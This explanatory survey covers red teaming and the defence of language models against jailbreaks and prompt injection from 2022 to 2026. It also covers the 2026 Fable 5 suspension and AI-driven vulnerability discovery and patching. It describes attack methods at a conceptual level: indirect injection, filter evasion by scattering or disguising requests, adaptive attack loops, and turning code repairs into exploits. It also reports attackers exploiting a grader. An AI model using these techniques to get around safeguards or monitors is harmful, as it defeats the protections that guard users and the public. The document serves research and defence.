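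Government testers also examine some products. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and act for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two conventional security flaws and at first thought them useless because other protections blocked them. Its testers then combined the flaws with an attack that takes over an agent by feeding it hostile instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

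The case is good evidence for outside testing, because OpenAI had already tested the product and had little to gain by inventing a flaw in it. It also supports the Microsoft team's advice to test conventional and model weaknesses together, since the attack needed both.

Companies also pay for work that doesn't immediately fix a flaw. By March 2025, OpenAI had received over a thousand applications for its security grants and funded 28 projects, some on prompt injection (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

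Some AI companies buy testing firms. OpenAI acquired Promptfoo to strengthen the security of its agents, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*. Established security companies have also bought machine-learning specialists. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI in 2025. These purchases give the buyer skills that are hard to hire, but a formerly independent tester then works for a company with products to sell.

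### Is red teaming for show?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming is "security theatre", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. The five Carnegie Mellon University researchers surveyed the research literature and examined six publicly reported exercises, on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON.

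Researchers found little agreement on what red teaming is. Some exercises tested for specific risks, such as those to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. A broad aim is supposed to encourage variety, yet testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. The choice of testers also shaped the results. Paid members of the public usually had fixed time limits and ordinary access, while experts could explore a difficult risk for longer and sometimes got a version of the model without safeguards.

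Of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a full data set, Anthropic's collection of 38,961 attacks. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective work in private, but they object to treating red teaming, as companies publicly describe it, as an answer to every worry about a model. A US executive order mentioned the practice eight times without settling who should do it, what they should look for or what should happen to the results. Feffer and colleagues argue that such general talk of red teaming does more to reassure regulators than to solve a problem.

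Microsoft's 2025 report addresses part of this criticism. Under its scheme, testers name the system, the person they imitate and the harm they are looking for, and the team tries to start from realistic harms instead of easy ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge doubts about red teaming and ask for common standards. But the report leaves unanswered several of the most important questions that Feffer and colleagues proposed for every exercise. Microsoft didn't report how many weaknesses the 80 operations found, how many it fixed, or whether anyone tested the fixes. The five case studies include only one repair, so readers can't tell whether Microsoft repaired most of what its testers found.

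OpenAI has published more numbers, but they have similar gaps. It reported that 53 issues were closed in a day but gave no total, so the figure is hard to judge. Its report that some approved patches were not yet in use is more convincing, since a company interested only in appearances would probably have left it out.

Three cases contradict the charge that the work is only for show. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked, Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems, and OpenAI slowed work on its models partly because of its own test results. Each lost a company money or embarrassed it. But two of the three came from outsiders, and all three concern particular events, so they provide little evidence about how thorough the routine testing is.

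A narrower criticism still holds. Regulators and customers learn almost nothing from a company's statement that it has "red-teamed" a model unless the company also says who tested it, for how long, with what access, and what happened to the flaws they found.

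## Defending language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection, 2022 to 2026

A company that releases a language model has to defend it against jailbreaks by its own users and prompt injections by strangers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the two usually lead to different harms. People mostly use jailbreaks to get knowledge that could endanger the public, while prompt injections harm particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

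### Commands and data in one stream

In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar but older attack on databases. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so an attacker could type something that the database would carry out as a further command. Programmers fixed this by sending the database a command with a blank in it and sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

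Language models receive instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, with nothing that strictly separates them. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but this is learned behaviour, like an image classifier's ability to recognise a panda, and it fails on some inputs. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests in the same way. This training doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge, and a request that looks unlike those used in training may still get an answer.

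In 2023 Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In this attack, the attacker leaves instructions in text that someone else's assistant will read, without talking to the model directly. The group demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), researchers have since found injected instructions on public web pages, and the opportunities for attack grow as companies connect models to more tools and outside data.

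Repetition helps attackers and red teams alike. A defence that stops 99 per cent of independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing at least once in 100 tries. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who keeps sending the same failed prompt may never succeed, and someone who learns from each failure will do better than this figure suggests. Closing suspicious accounts early helps the company, since an attacker who gets only ten tries has about a 10 per cent chance of success. This helps less against prompt injection, because a stranger can send the same message to a hundred different people.

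### Anthropic's filters

To defend a language model against jailbreaks, Anthropic trained two more language models as filters (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the second filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is writing it.

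The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the filters should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, for example, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry. A model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. To make the training examples more varied, the researchers then translated them, paraphrased them and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data.

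Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne to attack a prototype and told them how it was built. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with all of them. A grading program compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards.

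About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the unguarded model gave, and none got full detail on more than five. Some of the best scores came from exploiting the grader, for example with very long answers that happened to include many of the terms it checked for.

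The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary requests on Claude.ai, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. A later version used smaller filters and a longer list of permitted subjects. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests, the model blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the filters and 14 per cent without them.

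The best evidence of security came from the prototype, which human attackers had spent thousands of hours trying to break but which was too strict to use. The automated tests of the later version used attacks that Anthropic had assembled itself, on ten questions about chemical weapons.

### A cheaper version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, described two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could hide a request from the first filter by scattering it through harmless material. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, which looked harmless to the second filter because that filter never saw the question. Such disguises make the model less capable. Two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent and 32.3 per cent. The gap between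 those two scores suggests that an attacker who kept looking could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer together with the question. It needed 50 per cent more computation than the old pair of filters. They then reduced the computation by using a small filter to screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger filter. The small filter can raise many false alarms because a flagged exchange only gets a second check, which the user doesn't notice.

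In the final version, the cheap filter is a linear probe. As a language model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and the probe uses these instead of reading the text. If ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, the probe's score is

zₜ = w·ψₜ + b,

the same kind of weighted sum that early spam filters used. The probe adds almost nothing to the cost because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model takes about 8 billion.

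Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. A harmful conversation may open in exactly the same way as an innocent one, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating that opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ, and weight the error at each position by

exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ).

Positions where the probe gives a low score then count for very little. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop an answer. When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier scores the exchange and the system combines the two scores. This works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

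The table compares the four designs. In the table, "serious flaw" means an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | Serious flaws found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
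| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer designs use much less computation. They also seem to be more secure than the old filters, but the numbers are too small to rank the three designs against each other. Refusals fell less than they first appear to have. Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of 2025, but the newer copy of the old filters in these tests refused only 0.073 per cent.

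Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the old filters, after 27 hours of work on average. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding one. That result calls for some caution. The bounty hunters didn't find one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did. Cunningham and colleagues report that those experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

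### Training Gemini to ignore strangers

Google DeepMind tried to make the model itself resist hidden instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which Gemini acts as an agent with access to a user's private data. Automated attacks hide an instruction in material the agent will read, then repeatedly revise it based on the agent's responses. Google runs these attacks on successive versions of Gemini and trains the model on examples of them, so that it learns to carry out the user's request and ignore the hidden instruction.

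This is the text version of adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used on image classifiers in 2014. It adds no computation to each request and needs no separate filter. The company does the extra work during training instead, and has to repeat it for each new model. It also has to check that the model still follows legitimate instructions, since users sometimes want an assistant to act on what a document says. Google found that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's.

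Adversarial training can fail against attacks that differ from those used in training. Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 generation against prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro together with Model Armor, a filter that Google sells, and their automated search got past both more than 90 per cent of the time. The search received feedback from the filter after each attempt, which many real attackers wouldn't get, but the result shows that an attacker who could practise against these defences could usually get past them.

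### Restoring the blank

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposed CaMeL, a defence built on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow instructions an attacker has placed in the data it reads. As in conventional security, CaMeL restricts what untrusted data can do instead of relying on the model to recognise hostile data.

Suppose a user asks her email assistant to send a supplier's latest invoice to her accountant. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

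1. One language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that finds the supplier's latest message, takes out the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the invoice there.
2. A second language model reads the supplier's message and picks out the invoice. It can't use any tools, and its answer only fills a blank in the program.
3. The software that runs the program labels every piece of data with its source.
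4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might allow private files to go only to addresses that came from the user or her contacts.

Instructions hidden in the supplier's message can mislead the second model, but they can't add a step to the program. The rules guard against false data, which can do damage within a legitimate step, for instance if the program takes an address from the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this approach with an ordinary sandbox, which limits what a program may do but usually doesn't account for where its data came from. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still cause the program to send out private data in a plausible-looking message.

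Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an assistant with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the simulated agent tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* considers this drop modest because CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences on the same tasks.

Some requests don't suit the design. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email says, the first model can't write the program without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a false summary still gets through because it involves no forbidden action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even restricted Python is so flexible that it is hard to guarantee where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

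### Twelve defences

Researchers tested most of their defences for language models against a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general attack program that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, thought this was worse than the testing of image defences ten years earlier. In October 2025 they reported attacks on twelve published defences, chosen to cover a variety of methods.

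The researchers' attacks share a basic loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores how close each one came to working, keeps the most promising and uses them to write better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. One followed gradients, and another used rewards for success to train a language model to write attacks. A third had a language model revise the best prompts so far. The fourth used people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers picked an automated attack that they expected to work.

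| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks the attacker can't see | MELON | 95% |
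| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Prompt Sandwiching and Spotlighting let through as few as 1 per cent of the old attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the documents. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags the documents as containing an instruction. The search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without a description of how MELON works, and 95 per cent with a full description.

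On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. Gradient-based attacks were the least reliable, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as she can a pixel. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers manage without gradients. It also means that a company can't rely on a program to find all the weaknesses in its language model's defences, although AutoAttack does this fairly well for image classifiers.

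The success rates can't be compared closely, because the tests differed from one defence to the next. For Data Sentinel, the figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The researchers gave their attacks a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, rather than how much computing that took. They still considered detectors useful for stopping careless attackers. They didn't test Constitutional Classifiers or CaMeL, which several of them had helped to design.

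### Harder than the panda

Rando, Zhang and colleagues had given reasons to expect such results earlier that year, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They argued that language models had made the field's problems less clearly defined, because people disagree about which answers are harmful, whereas the right label for the altered panda was never in doubt. The problems are harder to solve because an attacker can write anything instead of adjusting each pixel slightly. They are harder to evaluate because automated attacks on text are weak and outsiders can't repeat a test on a commercial model after the company has changed it.

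Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work might bring little real progress. Carlini, a co-author, had made a similar point in 2024. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on the image problem in ten years with very limited progress, and that people working on language models had "a harder problem and maybe less time".

Anthropic's researchers made the problem more manageable by defending only a few dangerous subjects and concentrating on universal jailbreaks, which they could define and score. They didn't solve it, but they made a successful attack take many hours of skilled work. Whether that is good enough depends on what a single successful attack would let someone do, and the US government and Anthropic disagreed about this in June 2026.

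### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws. Fable 5 had additional safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of these safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

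On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. An export-control order then barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

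Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Government, private and in-house testers had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study attacks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no leading company could release models.

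The government published no technical evidence, and Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. The government's side of the argument comes mostly from unnamed officials, who accused Anthropic of knowing that a jailbreak could occur and of releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up a body to review such models, according to Axios, cited in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Jassy had told officials that the problem was serious and worth evaluating, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access*. He had also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models, not just Anthropic's.

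Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. More than 100 security specialists and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, quotes Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security and apparently the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She wrote that Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The Amazon researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. In her view, this should never have led to export controls.

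Her account shows why the case was hard to judge. Repairing code is one of the main uses of these models, and a model can't repair a security flaw without, in effect, finding it. Infosecurity Magazine's later article *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* makes the jailbreak look somewhat more serious than Anthropic's first statement did. It says that in one case the model had also produced an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anthropic maintained that nothing in the report required Mythos's special abilities.

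On 15 June Anthropic sent technical staff to talks led by the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director. According to Hindustan Times, they included Carlini; Logan Graham, who ran the team that evaluates models for risks; and Dave Orr, the head of safeguards. Commerce's testing unit, which had evaluated Fable 5 before its release, also took part.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring the models the next day. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed "to proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. The rest of the agreement is largely secret, which Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* criticizes.

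Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic said the answers that weren't blocked wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. It admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity, including a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

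## Language models that find software vulnerabilities, 2024 to 2026

The dispute over Fable 5 centred on the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in a program that let an attacker crash it, steal data or take it over. Red teams inside AI companies test new models for this skill because criminals could use it. By early 2026 the tests were finding real flaws in other people's software. Somebody had to report and repair these flaws, so teams formed to attack models came to run large programmes to fix browsers, databases and operating systems.

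### From random inputs to reading code

Fuzzing was for years one of the main automatic methods for finding vulnerabilities. It feeds a program large numbers of random inputs and watches for a crash. Google has run a free fuzzing service for open-source software since 2016. Fuzzing tends to miss flaws that only a rare combination of values triggers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg that a language model found after automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. A language model can read the code, work out which values might trigger a flaw, and write an input to test them.

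In 2024 Google's vulnerability researchers at Project Zero joined with Google DeepMind to build Big Sleep, an agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. That autumn it found a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before release. By the end of 2025, according to a ranking of the year's advances, Big Sleep and a start-up called AISLE had found dozens of critical flaws in Linux, SQLite and other basic software. AISLE quotes this ranking in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), a post announcing that its system had found all 12 new flaws reported in the encryption software OpenSSL in January 2026.

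DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Teams built systems that had to find flaws planted in open-source programs and repair them without human help. Because the organisers had planted the flaws, they knew how many there were to find, which nobody knows for ordinary software. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* notes that some teams built their systems around language models such as Claude. It also cites results from CyberGym, a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a new flaw in about 5 per cent of attempts, up from 2 per cent for Sonnet 4. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success, as they do with jailbreaks, and Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in more than a third of the projects this way.

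### Anthropic's red team turns to other people's code

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, its Frontier Red Team put the model in an isolated environment and had it look for flaws in open-source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), which used Anthropic's figure, the model needed little or no guidance to find more than 500 serious flaws that nobody had reported.

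*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Staff at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Nicholas Carlini, one of the writers, had moved from attacking machine-learning models to using one to find flaws in other software.

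Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, the model also wrote working exploits on its own, including a web browser exploit that combined four flaws.

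Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Aydogan (2026) reported in *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project in June.

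While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This suggests that the new model was much stronger.

### From suspicion to patch

A model that reads code produces many suspicions, some of them wrong, so most of the work comes after the search. The Indian Express (2026) lists the five stages in OpenAI's process. Suppose the software is a picture viewer that sets aside memory according to the width stated in each file:

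1. *Search.* Agents choose parts of the program that look worth attacking. One notices that the viewer never checks whether the stated width is true.
2. *Reproduce.* In an isolated environment, agents open a file with a false width and record what happens. If the viewer copes, they can drop the finding.
3. *Assess.* They try to establish whether an attacker could do more than crash the viewer, such as read private data or gain control of the computer.
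4. *Patch.* They write a correction that makes the viewer check the width.
5. *Human review.* Security researchers examine the exploit and the patch, and propose a severity, before anyone sends a report to the maintainers, the people who look after the software.

Reproducing reported flaws filters out many of the model's mistakes with little effort. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, observed that models increasingly do this filtering themselves, according to InfoQ (2026). But a crash only proves that the flaw exists. If an image viewer only opens pictures that its own company made, a file that states a false width may not matter, and a maintainer's judgment about this is usually more reliable than the model's.

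In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model through these stages on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Within 30 hours, the agents analysed 2,308 candidate flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them. They then wrote 948 working exploits that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, and demonstrated 291 information leaks. In June, OpenAI had found just over 24 such exploits with an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

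The run produced 948 exploits and cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $1,280 per exploit. The exploits targeted one common version of Linux, and an attacker would first need an account on the machine. OpenAI still advised assuming that an attacker with enough resources and any account on a machine without the latest patches effectively has full control of it. These figures are OpenAI's own, and it did not say how many of the flaws the maintainers had since repaired.

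### Reading the totals

The largest published total is from Glasswing's partners, who found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports another 5,500 from Anthropic's own scans between April and October, and gives the number rated high or critical severity as more than 33,000.

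According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the 129,000 figure comes from a survey based on 33 reports from partners. The partners classified their findings in different ways, and fewer than half said how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times greater. The total is probably too low because some partners didn't report, but outsiders can't check the factor of five from the survey.

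Anthropic publishes more detail about its own scans of open-source software. When it announced a new scanning service in October, its scans had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). The table compares the May counts from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) with the November counts from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

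| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, reviewed or not | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, reviewers had looked at one candidate in six. They judged 94 per cent of those to be real, but this figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious findings for review first.

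Mythos Preview is less reliable at rating a flaw's severity than at finding real flaws. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that people had assessed 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical, and that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent deserved the rating.

In a separate check, penetration testers examined 97 findings, across 48 projects, that an early version of the scanning service had rated high or critical. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was false. About one in eight would therefore have given maintainers nothing new to fix.

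### Why patching became the bottleneck

Anthropic wrote in May that the limit on progress in software security used to be finding flaws, and is now checking, reporting and patching them. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and said some now get hundreds at once. Each report takes two to eight hours of unbudgeted time, he told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). At that rate, a hundred reports would occupy one person for five to twenty working weeks.

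At first, maintainers complained mainly about the quality of AI-generated reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, closed his bug bounty after a flood of reports, and other projects banned people who sent bad AI-generated ones. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling", but by October 2026 he considered Anthropic's as good as those from people and sometimes better, even when nobody had reviewed them. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify these immediately.

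A maintainer can discard an obviously bad report in a few minutes, but a correct one needs a patch, so better reports don't necessarily mean less work. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said its security list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day, most of them correct. Carlini had several hundred more crashes that he hadn't had time to check, and was withholding them from the kernel's maintainers until he had.

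Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they could keep up. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Anthropic gave two reasons to expect a higher figure later: most deadlines had not yet passed, and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. It also conceded that it was adding to the load on an already overloaded system. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

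Companies fix vulnerabilities faster in their own code because they do not have to persuade anyone outside the company to accept the change. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

Large open-source projects can also fix vulnerabilities faster. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release of the Linux kernel now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, after several years at around 500. The people who run Linux still have to install the new version. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

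People who report vulnerabilities have begun to do more of the work of checking and fixing them. Andrew Nesbitt built a tool called Scrutineer for Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. It verifies each finding, identifies whom to contact and drafts a repair, because maintainers' attention is "a finite resource" (Nesbitt, 2026). The security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, went further and wrote patches for the projects it examined. By 22 June it had proposed 64 changes and maintainers had accepted 37, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some of these added tests or features that maintainers had long wanted, so not all were security repairs.

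According to OpenAI, Trail of Bits engineers on the same project used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a fuzzing laboratory in less than a day. They estimated that building it by hand would have taken several weeks.

### New rules for disclosure

Under the usual convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The deadline pressures companies that would otherwise ignore reports. It works less well for volunteers who receive fifty valid reports in a week.

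Anthropic normally sends each finding to one of six security firms, which reproduces the flaw, assesses its severity and writes the report. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received 1,862 reports through this process. Some of the remaining findings were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many of the others.

A further 3,225 findings had gone straight to maintainers without this check, often because the maintainers had asked for them. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October 2026, made this a regular service. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that some projects had asked for everything the model had found in their code, including unreviewed findings.

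Maintainers of important projects can apply for free, repeated scans. They tell the scanner what to test, which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity, which should lead to fewer findings based on a misunderstanding of the software. Each report describes the suspected flaw and how to reproduce it and, where possible, includes a patch. No one at Anthropic checks the report first, so Anthropic starts the 90-day deadline only if it later confirms the flaw through its ordinary process. Projects can pause the reports or leave the scheme.

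OSS Scanner moves the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers, who have the least time. Participation is voluntary, and Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with confirmed serious reports. That restriction is sensible, but it means the service does little for a neglected project with one volunteer.

Duplicate reports are a drawback of skipping review. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November total was much lower because Anthropic had stopped counting many findings that duplicated others it had reported, along with some that it had withdrawn (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers may already have spent time on these reports.

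To prove what it has found without helping attackers, Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding, which is a short string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, and changing one letter of the description produces a completely different hash. When the deadline passes, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The dashboard listed 7,349 hashes in November. A hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real. The date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can only be sure that the description existed by the day the hash appeared.

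### Who may use the strongest models

Defenders and attackers may ask a model for the same thing, such as an exploit that shows whether a flaw is serious, so filters that read the request can't reliably tell them apart. AI companies therefore began to check who was asking. In May 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions than the public version of GPT-5.5. A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

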